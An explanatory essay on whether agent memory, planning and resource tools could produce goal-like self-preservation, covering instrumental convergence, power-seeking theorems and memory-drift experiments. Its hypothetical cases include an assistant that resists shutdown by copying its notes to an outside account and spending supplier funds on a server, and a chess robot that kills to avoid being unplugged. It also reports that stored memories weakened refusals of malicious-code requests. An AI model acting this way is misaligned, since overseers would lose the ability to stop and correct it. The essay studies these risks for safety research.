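# Whether goal-like behaviour can emerge from ordinary engineering features such as memory, planning and resource management

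## What it would mean for a system to be organised around its own persistence

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model works through a task over many steps, reading files, sending messages and running other software. Engineers who build agents keep running into the same problems. The agent does not retain information from the day before, loses track of a long task, overspends, or stops when a server fails. Engineers usually address these problems by adding a part, such as a memory, a planner, a budget tracker, or a program that restarts the agent after a crash.

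Features such as memory, planning and resource management each help an agent carry on with its work. Could enough of them together produce a system whose behaviour is organised around carrying on, even though nobody chose that aim? This matters for AI safety because people need to be able to stop, correct and replace the software they run. The question is easy to muddle because a program that restarts after a crash, an agent that asks for another hour to finish a report, and an agent that values its own continuation can look identical to somebody who only checks whether the system is still running.

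### From a single call to an agent

A language model is a large mathematical function whose numerical settings, called parameters, are learned in training. In a single call, it receives text and computes the probability of each possible next word fragment. Software picks a fragment, appends it to the text and repeats the computation until the reply is complete, when the computation stops. The call doesn't change the parameters, and the model carries nothing over to the next call. In a chat, the model seems to remember earlier messages because the surrounding software sends them again with each new one. The software can send only as much as fits in the context window, the limited amount of text the model can take into account at once.

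Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, accordingly describes a bare model as a "stateless inference engine". Turning it into something that acts over time is the job of the agent scaffold, the software around the model (tool access, memory, planner, scheduler) that lets it act over many steps. Many engineers call it a harness. The scaffold runs a loop. It assembles a text, sends it to the model and reads the reply. If the reply contains a request to search a mailbox, the scaffold performs the search, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) writes one turn of such a loop as

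$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, h_t, w_t, \mathcal{E}_t).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, and $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, either a message to the user or a tool call. The probability of each action depends on the task $x$, the history so far $h_t$, a working state $w_t$ and a selection $\mathcal{E}_t$ of skills stored from earlier experience. Recuris, the system the paper describes, keeps $\theta$ fixed and changes only the external memory machinery, which changes the agent's later behaviour.

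The formula also shows what engineers change when they add a feature. Some features change what is to the right of the bar, others widen the range of possible actions, and a few determine whether there will be a next step.

Some loops leave little for the model to decide. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes workflows, which follow a path fixed in code, from agents, in which the model directs its own process and use of tools. Foster draws a similar line using a Kubernetes operator, a program that keeps a group of servers in the state its owner has specified. The operator acts unprompted, but it applies corrective steps that a developer wrote in advance, whereas an agent generates its steps as it runs. Anyone can therefore read the operator's steps beforehand to see whether one of them keeps the program going, which isn't possible with an agent.

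### An operations assistant, one feature at a time

Suppose the office manager of a fifteen-person company that imports kitchen equipment starts using a language model for orders, invoices and deliveries. At first she has only a chat window, so she pastes each email in and copies the draft reply out. She no longer has to do this once the assistant has tools to search the mailbox, read the stock database and place orders.

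The next problem is that the assistant forgets. Anthropic's engineers, quoted in VentureBeat, wrote of long-running agents that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". So every Monday the manager explains again that one supplier rejects invoices without an order number. The company's developer adds memory across sessions by giving the assistant a file where it writes notes at the end of one session and reads them at the start of the next.

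Closing the books at the end of the month takes thirty steps over two days, and the assistant tends to do the easy ones and lose track of the rest. A planner fixes this by listing the steps and ticking them off. For long programming jobs, Anthropic similarly had one agent turn a product specification into a task list and another work through it one feature at a time.

Long jobs also cost money and fill the context window. Anthropic points out that an agent in a loop generates more and more data that could matter for the next step, and something has to choose what goes into the limited space. The developer therefore adds a tracker that shows the assistant the remaining monthly budget and how full the context window is.

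The last additions run outside the model. A supervisor program restarts the assistant when the server fails, and a timer prompts it at intervals to check for late deliveries. OpenClaw, a program for running agents, has such a timer, called a heartbeat. By default it starts a turn every thirty minutes so the model can raise anything that needs attention.

The developer never gave the assistant an interest in its own survival, and having all these features does not guarantee that a system will behave as an agent in any strong sense. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, calls it a common mistake to treat agency as the sum of components such as memory, tools and planning, and argues that it depends on how they work together. Ferreira offers a theory and no experiments, but the warning against counting features is fair. Ferreira also observes that something external, such as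 a request, an event or a schedule, activates most current agents. This is true of the assistant, since a timer starts each turn and the model affects only what happens during it.

### Dispositions and goals

A glass is fragile even while it sits in a cupboard. Philosophers call such a property a disposition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they usually pair a disposition with a stimulus and a characteristic manifestation, as when sugar is put in water and dissolves. David Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* rejects the obvious definition, on which a thing has a disposition to give a certain response if it would give that response when it met the stimulus. Lewis credits the refutation to C. B. Martin. The definition fails because a disposition can appear or vanish just when somebody tests for it. This is easy to arrange in software. If a scaffold inserts a new instruction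 whenever a shutdown notice arrives, the agent's reaction shows the effect of the instruction and little about any tendency the agent had before.

An agent's disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way across varied situations, so a single reaction to one prompt does not establish it. A disposition need not involve a goal. The assistant may save its notes before every session ends because the notes file contains an instruction to do so, without anything in the system representing preserved notes as an outcome to bring about.

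*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) approaches the question of when a tendency should be called a goal by asking how an opponent might predict the moves of a chess-playing computer. In the physical stance, the opponent traces the physical state of the circuits, which would work in principle but take far too long in practice. In the design stance, the opponent reads the program and assumes that it runs as designed. In the intentional stance, the opponent asks what the best move would be, given the aim of winning, the rules and the information the computer has. Dennett thought that only the intentional stance was manageable against the best chess computers of the day, because their programs had become too complex even for their designers to follow. He claimed only that ascribing beliefs and desires to the computer works for predicting its moves, and left aside whether it really has them.

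The method can be applied to anything if it is used without restraint. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) gives the example of a lectern that supposedly believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. We can correctly predict from this that the lectern will stay put, but everybody knew that already, so the supposed desire adds no predictive power. A thermostat is a slightly better candidate, but an engineer who understands the switch can predict its behaviour just as well without the idea that it "wants" a warm room. Attributing a goal is more useful with the chess program, which is likely to find another plan if its first is blocked. An opponent who knows only what the program is aiming at can anticipate this without having seen its code.

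By that contrast, behaviour is goal-directed if an observer can predict it better by assuming the system steers towards an outcome than by using any simpler rule. This is stricter than it may seem, because behaviour can fit the assumption of a goal without meeting the definition. An assistant that has run for six months without a break fits the theory that it steers towards continuing, but so does the server it runs on.

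How well a stance predicts behaviour is a matter of fact, even though an observer is free to choose the stance. One objection is that predictability depends on who is predicting. Dennett considers Martians so good at physics that they could forecast human behaviour particle by particle, and replies that they would still miss a real pattern if they never saw people as having aims. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turned the contrast between stances into a probability calculation, one of several formal measures of goal-directedness. The objection matters in practice for the operations assistant, because an engineer can read its scaffold, which is ordinary code, far more easily than its model. An observer should therefore account for whatever the code explains before attributing the remaining behaviour to a goal.

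Dennett also imagines enriching the thermostat by giving it eyes, ears, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy its own fuel. He is concerned with meaning, and points out that the more he adds, the harder it becomes to use the device for anything except heating that room. The assistant has grown in a comparable way, but its memory, budget tracker and restart routine serve whatever task comes along, whereas the thermostat's additions all bear on temperature. The most obvious thing the assistant's additions have in common is that they help it keep running.

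### Three ways of carrying on

Suppose a server crashes while an assistant is processing a batch of invoices, and five minutes later the assistant resumes the same batch. This is mechanical persistence, which is continuation that restart, retry or replication machinery produces with no goal involved. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes such machinery. The session log, a record of everything that has happened, is stored outside the harness. When a harness fails, a new one starts, fetches the log and resumes from the last event. This recovery does not depend on the model having a goal, and the restart would work just as well with a model that produced gibberish.

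Now suppose the assistant is reconciling the accounts, due at noon on Friday, when it reads that the server will go down for maintenance on Thursday night. It asks the manager to move the maintenance to Friday afternoon. This is instrumental persistence, in which the assistant tries to keep running because that helps it achieve some other goal. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) points out that this requires no wish to live, since a system that is off cannot finish its task. The telltale sign is that the assistant stops making such requests when the reason for them is gone, so it doesn't object to the next maintenance notice once the accounts are in.

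*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) states the condition as an inequality. In simplified notation, the system has a reason to continue when

$$V(\text{continue}) > V(\text{stop}),$$

where $V$ is the value that the system's criterion assigns, given the history so far, to a policy of continuing or of accepting interruption, with all costs counted. A well-known argument, instrumental convergence, holds that almost any goal gives a system some reason to stay in operation. But the inequality can easily fail. The task may be complete, another system may be able to take over, or the criterion may itself favour authorised interruption. Even where it holds, it describes an incentive. Actual resistance to shutdown would also take a policy that acts on the incentive and some available action that can affect the interruption.

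Terminal persistence, which is continuation pursued for its own sake, needs a stranger example. The company is switching to another product, and the manager has announced that the assistant will be shut down on Friday. Every task is finished or reassigned except one supplier payment. Before Friday, the assistant copies its notes to an outside account and spends the money meant for the supplier on a new server. These actions help none of its tasks and interfere with the payment.

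Altman (2026), in *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*, formally distinguishes agents that have survival as a terminal aim from agents that pursue it only instrumentally. The first kind chooses the policy that maximises $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t \mathbb{1}[\text{alive}_t]]$, where $\mathbb{1}[\text{alive}_t]$ equals one at every step at which the agent still exists. The second maximises $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t]$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. In both formulas, the discount $\gamma$ makes later steps count for less. If an agent can collect reward only while it runs, both kinds will avoid shutdown, and Altman stresses that their behaviour may then look the same.

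The two objectives lead to different behaviour when continuing to run earns nothing or loses money. Continuing at a loss is stronger evidence that a system is organised around its own persistence, because an agent that is indifferent between running and stopping may keep running when it earns nothing. Even the supplier's lost money does not prove this, because a forgotten backup routine could have copied the notes, and a careless line in the notes file ("always keep a server available") could have prompted the purchase.

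### Which prediction wins, and about what

Suppose two observers who know the scaffold's code predict the assistant's behaviour at each stage, from the chat window to the full set of features. One assumes that it does its assigned task, and the other that it steers towards continuing. The question is after which additions, if any, the second observer predicts better. The two will usually agree, and those cases can't show which assumption is better. The informative cases are those where the task is over, where it calls for stopping, or where a replacement would do it better.

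In those situations an observer looks for persistence-favouring actions, which make the system likelier to keep running, or to keep its memory or resources, beyond what its assigned task requires. Renting a server for a year to finish a two-day job qualifies, but renting it for two days does not. Whether an action counts therefore depends heavily on how the task is worded. If the manager's instruction was to "watch the deliveries at all times", the task has no end, and the observer who predicts from it will also expect the assistant to keep running. Both observers need the assignment in writing before they start, because otherwise the one who favours the task can reinterpret it afterwards to explain any action.

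"It" could refer to the model, an instance or the deployed system. The model is the trained set of parameters, and the same model may serve thousands of companies at once. An instance is one running copy of an agent with its own memory and task history, here the assistant at this firm. The deployed system includes the model, the instance, the scaffold, the supervisor program, the timer and the accounts that pay for them.

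A tendency can belong to one part of a system, such as the model or its memory, and not to another. Anthropic's engineers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up tasks too early as it approached its context limit, so they added resets to the harness to compensate. When they ran Claude Opus 4.5 in the same harness, the behaviour disappeared, which suggests that it came from the model. In Recuris, by contrast, the model's parameters stay frozen while the system's memory changes what it does later, so two instances of the same model could in principle come to react differently to a shutdown notice.

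The deployed system can persist even when neither the model nor the instance steers towards anything. Ferreira distinguishes an agent's owner, who keeps it running and can shut it down, from its principal, who may be a different party, on whose behalf it acts and who can withdraw its authority. If the office manager dismisses the assistant but the vendor never turns off the timer, the assistant will keep waking every half hour even though it has no work to do.

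It is also unclear what would count as the system continuing. In Anthropic's design, a new harness resumes work after a crash, and the log carries over. Foster asks whether an agent whose memory moves to a new substrate is still the same agent, and which of two copies is the original. Suppose the operations assistant learns that a newer model will replace the one it runs on, and it writes unusually thorough notes for its successor. An observer who equates continuing with keeping the same model will record this as accepting replacement, while one who equates it with keeping the same memory will record it as an act of persistence. Researchers therefore have to choose a definition before testing. Memory and task history distinguish one instance from another, so it is natural to track whether they survive, and to record separately what happens to the model and the wider system.

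## The argument that almost any goal favours staying in operation

A system can try to stay in operation because doing so serves another goal, without any wish to live, so this behaviour might appear in systems built for mundane purposes. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have several troublesome tendencies of this kind unless their designers take care to prevent them. His standard example is a chess-playing robot.

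### The chess robot

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, explains the reasoning. The robot's utility function, a rule that scores every possible future, rewards only winning as many chess games as possible against good players. The robot always takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average score of the futures that might follow, weighted by probability. Futures in which somebody unplugs the robot score badly because it wins no more games. An action that makes unplugging less likely therefore scores higher than an otherwise similar action that doesn't. Preventing its own unplugging becomes one of the robot's subgoals, although the utility function has no term for survival. If the robot expects the roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, permanently stopping the roboticist scores higher still, and the utility function doesn't penalise murder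 because it covers only chess.

By the same reasoning, the robot would store its data redundantly, keep copies in several places, acquire money and computing power, and resist a programmer who wants it to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Engineers also install redundant storage and dispersed backups to make services reliable, so their presence alone in a running system doesn't show whether an engineer or the system itself put them there.

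Omohundro calls these tendencies drives, meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Nobody has to install a drive, because it follows from the robot's goal, its knowledge of its situation and its habit of choosing whatever serves the goal best. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, objects to the word because it suggests something more visceral. Most people have good reason to file a tax return, whatever else they want, but nobody would say that they have a drive to do it.

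The definition also allows for exceptions, since a designer can counteract a drive by changing the goal. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, mentions "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off, and sets them aside as irrelevant to most real systems. That seems too quick, because finishing the invoices and then stopping, or stopping whenever the manager asks, are ordinary goals for office software.

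### From one robot to a general thesis

Bostrom turned the example into a general claim, the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that some things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources. The thesis is meant to allow predictions about an agent without knowing its final goals, the things it values for their own sake.

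Bostrom argues that an agent with a goal that extends some way into the future has a reason to preserve itself, because if it is still around later, it can often help achieve the goal then. He adds that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognise such reasons. A system that never works out that a maintenance window will interrupt its task has the same reason to object as one that does, but it won't act on that reason.

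It is less clear what the agent has reason to preserve. Bostrom points out that software can move between machines and be copied exactly, so an agent may have little reason to preserve a particular physical implementation as long as something continues to pursue its goal. On this view, the operations assistant should accept replacement by a newer model that will take over the same accounts. Omohundro agrees that having copies makes the loss of any one less serious, but expects each copy to protect itself anyway, because it can be more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of any other agent's. Whether an agent resists replacement would then depend heavily on how much it trusts its successor.

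### Counting the goals that favour shutdown

Both arguments rely on examples, which a critic can suspect were chosen to fit the conclusion. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove a theorem instead. They use Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of choice over time. The model has a finite set of states. In each one, the agent picks an action that determines the next state, possibly with an element of chance. A reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy collects more reward after later rewards are reduced by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Shutdown is a terminal state, which the agent can never leave.

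A small case shows how the counting works. Suppose an agent stands at a fork. One branch leads to shutdown. The other leads to a junction, from which the agent can go on to any of three outcomes, A, B or C, and stay there for good. Nobody knows the agent's reward function, so draw the rewards of the four outcomes independently from the same continuous distribution. Let the agent care only about its average reward in the long run, so that whatever it collects on the way makes no difference. The optimal policy then heads for the outcome with the highest reward, and it chooses shutdown only if that happens to be shutdown:

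$$P(\text{shutdown is optimal}) = P\big(r_0 > \max(r_A, r_B, r_C)\big) = \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

Here $r_0$ is the reward for being shut down. All four rewards are drawn in the same way, so each has a one in four chance of being the highest. The optimal policy therefore avoids shutdown with probability 3/4. With $n$ outcomes beyond the junction, that probability is $n/(n+1)$.

That number depends on several assumptions. All four rewards are drawn from the same distribution, so shutdown is as likely as any other outcome to have the highest reward. The rewards don't have to be independent, as long as swapping the outcomes' labels leaves the probabilities unchanged. The distribution is continuous, which rules out ties. The agent must be able to reach each outcome with certainty and without penalty, and it must choose optimally. The number of outcomes matters most. If the junction led to only one, the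 chance of avoiding shutdown would drop to one half, so in this model continuing to exist has no advantage beyond giving the agent more outcomes to choose from.

The agent's patience matters too. Give the junction its own reward $r_J$, which the agent collects once as it passes through, and draw all the rewards uniformly between 0 and 1. After multiplying both totals by $1-\gamma$, shutdown is worth $r_0$ and continuing is worth $(1-\gamma)r_J + \gamma\max(r_A, r_B, r_C)$. A uniform $r_0$ falls below any given number between 0 and 1 with a probability equal to that number, so the chance that continuing is better equals the average value of continuing:

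$$P(\text{continuing is optimal}) = (1-\gamma)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} + \gamma\cdot\tfrac{3}{4} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{\gamma}{4}.$$

An agent with $\gamma = 0$ looks only at the next state and is as likely to choose shutdown as to avoid it. Its chance of avoiding shutdown rises to three in four only as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

Turner and colleagues also show how to count without choosing a distribution. Any four different rewards, say 10, 4, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of them, and the other 18 favour continuing. In the general proof, whenever an assignment makes shutdown optimal, swapping the rewards of shutdown and A makes continuing optimal. Different assignments remain different after the swap, so those that favour shutdown can't outnumber those that favour continuing. A claim about "most" reward functions in the paper means that, for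 any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the larger set of outcomes as favour the smaller one.

The theorem applies whenever the larger set contains a relabelled copy of the smaller one. Shutdown easily meets this condition because it is a single state. The paper's example is the video game Pac-Man with its scoring removed. If a ghost catches the player, the game freezes on one final screen, whereas a living player can still reach thousands of different long-run patterns. For an agent that maximises its long-run average reward, avoiding immediate death is therefore optimal under most ways of assigning rewards, even though few of these resemble the game's real scoring.

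The word "power" in the title has a technical meaning. The power of a state is roughly how well an optimal agent would do from there on average, across the goals it might have:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

$V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most discounted reward the agent can collect from state $s$ under reward function $R$. Subtracting $R(s)$ excludes the reward for already being in $s$, and the fraction in front keeps the total finite. With uniform rewards, the shutdown state in the small case has power 1/2 and the junction has 3/4. Avoiding shutdown is therefore power-seeking, though power in this sense does not involve control over other people. In one of the paper's environments, the action that leads to more power is optimal with a probability of only one third, so it is not true by definition that optimal policies seek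 power.

### From optimal policies to trained ones

The theorem describes optimal policies, which no deployed agent has. Turner and colleagues concede that learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments and that in most real tasks the agent can observe only part of the state, though they expect their main conclusions to hold in these cases too.

One of their own examples shows how an imperfect agent can differ from an optimal one. An agent can go left, where two outcomes are easy to reach, or right, where there are three outcomes. Two of the three on the right each require one particular action out of $10^{10^{10}}$, which an agent learning by trial and error will practically never find. An optimal agent has more options on the right, but this agent has only one usable option there and two on the left. Similarly, an operations assistant that doesn't know it can rent a server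 will behave as if it can't. Telling it about the rental service, in a tool description or a note from an earlier session, adds an option even if the model stays the same.

Training does not pick reward functions at random, which is a harder problem for the argument. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calls facts about rearranged rewards "motivationally inert", because an agent acts on the values it has and not on permutations of them. He gives the example of a man who could either help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values the two outcomes at 1 and −100. Adding the options of blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favour a crime, but hardly makes the man more likely to have grown up a criminal.

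The best reply is that the theorem was meant to describe only the situation before anything is known about the reward function. Turner and colleagues say that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and warn that it may be hard to find one without bad incentives. That is reasonable, but it means the three-in-four figure can't be applied to a trained agent. Training could shift the odds either way. A system rewarded only for completed tasks gets nothing if somebody stops it halfway, so shutdown at that point would have an unusually low reward. If its trainers also reward it for obeying stop requests, shutdown on request could have an unusually high reward.

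Thorstad expects capable systems to learn sensible values from broad training. To illustrate this, he asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer quickly, and to say whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up the research. It answered that it would not, and gave good moral reasons. But this is weak evidence about agents, because a model can describe the right choice in a conversation and still act differently many steps into a task.

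Thorstad's other objection to the counting argument is that its result depends on how the modeller divides up the states. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Similarly, if the small case has ten distinguishable ways of being off and the agent can pick among them, the optimal policy chooses one of the ten with probability 10/13. Defenders of the theorem could accept this result, but then the danger has an easy remedy. Or they could answer that a sophisticated agent would see that the ten states are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy for that answer, but points out that it abandons the counting argument.

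If the goal is to get invoices processed, the ten ways of being off are equally useless, while the outcomes of continuing differ in how many invoices get done. The argument therefore still works for this goal, but only by relying on what the goal is, which the theorem was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Coherent choice and goals

The chess robot example and the theorem both assume an agent that maximises something. One common defence of this assumption is that agents with incoherent preferences can be exploited. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a trader can charge it a small fee for each swap and repeat the cycle until the agent runs out of money. Training should weed out behaviour that is certain to lose, so, on this argument, well-optimised agents will act like maximisers of expected utility. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, cites Eliezer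 Yudkowsky for this idea and is sceptical of it, although he too adopts expected-utility maximisation as a working assumption.

Rohin Shah, one of Turner's co-authors, has argued that coherent choice does not by itself imply goal-directedness. For any program, one can define a utility function that gives 1 to every history in which the program does what its code makes it do, and 0 to every other history. The program maximises this function perfectly. An assistant that shuts down immediately when asked also maximises a function of this kind, and so does Dennett's lectern. Since every possible behaviour does, an observer cannot infer from this whether a system will resist being switched off.

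The usual response is to allow only utility functions over outcomes in the world, such as games won or invoices paid, and to exclude those over the agent's own conduct. Coherence then does constrain behaviour. Turner and Tarsney both work within this restriction, since Turner assigns rewards to states and Tarsney assigns utilities to final outcomes. But the restriction is a further assumption about the system's goals, and it doesn't follow from the consistency of the system's choices. Thorstad likewise notes that it isn't obvious that artificial agents are well modelled as optimising goals. An observer has to establish whether an agent built on a language model fits that description by watching what it does.

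### Useful to have, and worth pursuing

Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that Bostrom's thesis contains a bad inference even if agents maximise utility over outcomes. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because of the time it would take and the chance of failure. Something can be valuable to have without being rational to pursue. Thorstad makes the same point with the example of robbing a bank, which he wouldn't do even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

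Gallow then asks what a perfectly rational agent would choose if its desires were a random sample from all possible desires. He finds three biases: towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. He finds no bias towards survival as such. This matches the small case, where the agent is equally likely to prefer continuing or stopping when continuing leads to only one outcome. An agent whose sole aim is to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources first, because that would delay the milk.

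Tarsney gives the strongest defence of the claim that almost any goal favours survival. He represents a situation as the set of lotteries the agent can choose from, where a lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, which is whatever happens without it. A surviving agent could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, and usually has others besides, so its set contains the destroyed agent's set. Tarsney proves that when one set contains another in this way, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose the larger one, provided that the random process treats all outcomes alike, could produce any pattern of utilities and has almost no chance of making the agent indifferent between all outcomes. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent almost certainly chooses it,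 and will accept at least a small loss or risk to get it.

This partly answers the complaint about costs, but leaves open how large a cost the agent would accept. It also assumes that an agent that survives can reproduce the effects of its own absence by doing nothing, which Tarsney admits is an idealisation. The operations assistant can't quite do that, since it runs up a server bill even when idle, and the manager may put off hiring somebody because she thinks the assistant is handling the work.

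Tarsney himself identifies a limit on how much such results can predict. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes and has two options. The first rules out the outcome it likes least and leaves the other three equally likely. The second gives its favourite outcome a probability of 1/2 and each of the others 1/6. An agent that dislikes only one outcome does better with the first option, which raises its chance of a good result from 5/6 to certainty. An agent that cares about only one outcome does better with the second, which raises the chance of that outcome from 1/3 to 1/2. Without knowing something about the agent's goals, nobody can say which option gives it more power or which it is more likely to choose. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can avoid this problem.

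He expects the thesis to be most predictive for agents with a real chance of near-absolute power, which would be attractive to an agent with almost any goal. He expects it to be less predictive for agents whose power is limited and who would lose other options by seeking it. An assistant in a fifteen-person company is an agent of this second kind. If staying on means overspending its budget or deceiving the manager, the general argument isn't enough to predict what it will do.

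Much of Thorstad's paper disputes a stronger claim, that many intelligent agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He observes that Turner and colleagues only conjecture the step from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources at others' expense. His objection does not affect the weaker claim about shutdown, since an agent can resist being switched off without disempowering anybody.

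### What has to be true of the agent

The arguments that survive these objections apply to a particular kind of agent in a particular kind of situation. Suppose an agent expects to be stopped with probability $p$ if it simply carries on with its work, and with probability $q$ if it first does something about it, at a cost $c$. That cost includes any weight its goal gives to obeying the people in charge. Acting against the stop is worthwhile, by the agent's own standard, if

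$$\gamma\,(p-q)\,(V_{\text{run}} - V_{\text{stop}}) > c,$$

where the two values measure how well the goal fares later if the agent is running or stopped. Even when the goal fares better with the agent running, three further conditions have to hold.

The argument requires the agent to give weight to outcomes beyond the present step. When $\gamma = 0$, the left side is zero. It is also zero for a system that gives no weight to anything after its current reply.

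The agent must also be able to represent being stopped. If nothing in its predictions corresponds to a shutdown, then $p$, $q$ and $V_{\text{stop}}$ do not affect its choice, however much it stands to lose. This condition applies to agents that choose by predicting consequences, but training can also produce an agent that avoids shutdown out of habit. An optimal Pac-Man policy could be a table that lists one move for each screen, with nothing in it that stands for death. Such a policy is disposed to stay alive, but an observer who knows the table does not need to attribute a goal to it.

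Finally, some available action must change the chance of being stopped, so that $p$ and $q$ differ, and an agent that works out consequences must know that the action has this effect. When the operations assistant was only a chat window, it could do little more than ask the manager, in a draft, to keep it running. With access to the mailbox, it can ask the hosting company to postpone the maintenance, and with a payment account it can rent a second server.

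## How memory turns past outcomes into stable dispositions

An assistant that keeps notes on what worked can develop a habit in a few weeks of use, without any retraining of the underlying model. Whether such a habit could favour the assistant's own continuation depends on what is added to the notes and what is kept.

### From one outcome to a habit

Suppose a delivery of saucepans is late. The operations assistant offers the supplier early payment, the pans arrive two days later, and the manager replies "great work". At the end of the session, the assistant notes that early payment sped up the delivery. A month later it reads the note, makes the same offer to a different supplier and records another success. After several rounds, it condenses the entries into one line: "If a delivery is late, offer early payment." By then the company regularly pays for goods it hasn't received, though nobody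 chose that policy.

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of memory designs, writes the cycle as two equations:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta\big(x_t,\ \mathcal{R}(M_t, x_t),\ g_t\big), \qquad M_{t+1} = \mathcal{U}(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t).$$

In the first equation, which is much like the formula for Recuris, $x_t$ is the current input, $\mathcal{R}$ reads from the memory store $M_t$, and $g_t$ represents the active goals. In the second, $\mathcal{U}$ builds the next store from the old one, the input, the action, the environment's response $o_t$ and any reward-like signal $r_t$, such as the manager's praise. The action appears in both equations, so what the agent does now affects what it will read later. The parameters $\theta$ again stay fixed.

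The agent in the saucepan example may not correct the habit by itself. Once it offers early payment every time a delivery is late, its notes contain no late delivery that it handled differently, so it can't learn from them that the suppliers would have shipped anyway.

Each stage of the cycle can distort the record, starting with the selection of what to store. Some systems follow a fixed rule, such as summarising after a set number of turns. In others the model calls a tool to save or delete a note, and a few developers train the model to manage its memory well. Du considers the choice between these methods perhaps the most consequential in the whole design, and the least discussed.

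The agent then summarises its history, because the context window has limited room. Du describes an agent that handles 50 interactions a day and compresses its history at least three times in a week. An instruction from the first day, "never call the production database directly", may survive the first compression but be lost by the third because it came up only once. A summary can also add information that was not in the source. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an office assistant that read two emails, one promising an employee £15,000 in severance pay and the other promising a colleague £25,000. Its memory merged them into a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000, a figure that appeared in neither email.

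Retrieval then selects a few stored entries for the current step, usually those most similar to the input, which may not be the most useful. Finally, the model reads them alongside its instructions and the user's request. These are all text to a language model, and a note the agent wrote can work much like an order. In another of Al-Tawaha and colleagues' examples, an agent writes itself a note about how to run a server health check. When a user later asks for the check, the agent follows the note and exposes login credentials in the process.

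### Experiments on accumulated experience

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether experience alone can make an agent less safe. One of their agents, SE-Agent, writes software and distils strategies from its past attempts. They built it on Qwen3-Coder-480B and ran it for three rounds on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. Then they gave the model 160 requests for malicious code, such as viruses and ransomware, with and without the distilled strategies in its context.

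Without the strategies, the model refused 99.4% of the 160 requests and fulfilled one, an attack success rate of 0.6%. With the strategies, it refused 54.4% and fulfilled 33, an attack success rate of 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, it neither refused nor produced code that counted as a success. The strategies came from fixing bugs, and nobody had planted anything harmful in them.

However, besides adding the strategies, the second prompt encouraged the model to learn from earlier successful tasks, while the first only called it a helpful coding assistant. A cleaner comparison would have kept that encouragement and replaced the strategies with irrelevant text of the same length. When Shao and colleagues added an instruction to treat memories as reference material and decide independently, refusals recovered to 66.9%, regaining 12.5 of the 45 lost percentage points, and attack success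 fell to 13.1%. Since wording had that effect, it could also explain some of the original loss.

Their other memory experiment is more like the saucepan example. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each, the agent saw six past experiences, three successes and three failures, and then a new request. In the paper's medical example, earlier patients had responded well to reassurance and deep breathing, and the agent offered the same to a user who had been shot. Leading models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed such shortcuts in more than 60% of cases. Of the seven models tested, GPT-5 had the lowest rate and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest.

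With no memory in the prompt, all the models had an unsafe rate of zero. This control is useful but may be weaker than it looks, because the language model that judged the answers had to decide whether memories of earlier interactions had led the agent to an inappropriate decision. If it answered the same question in the control runs, it could hardly have said yes. The prompt for the customer service cases also stated that an interaction was successful if the customer's satisfaction score was at least 90, and listed how often each action had succeeded, so these agents didn't have to discover what earned approval. The experiment shows how readily they put a stated measure of success ahead of the customer's or the company's interests once their memories favoured doing so.

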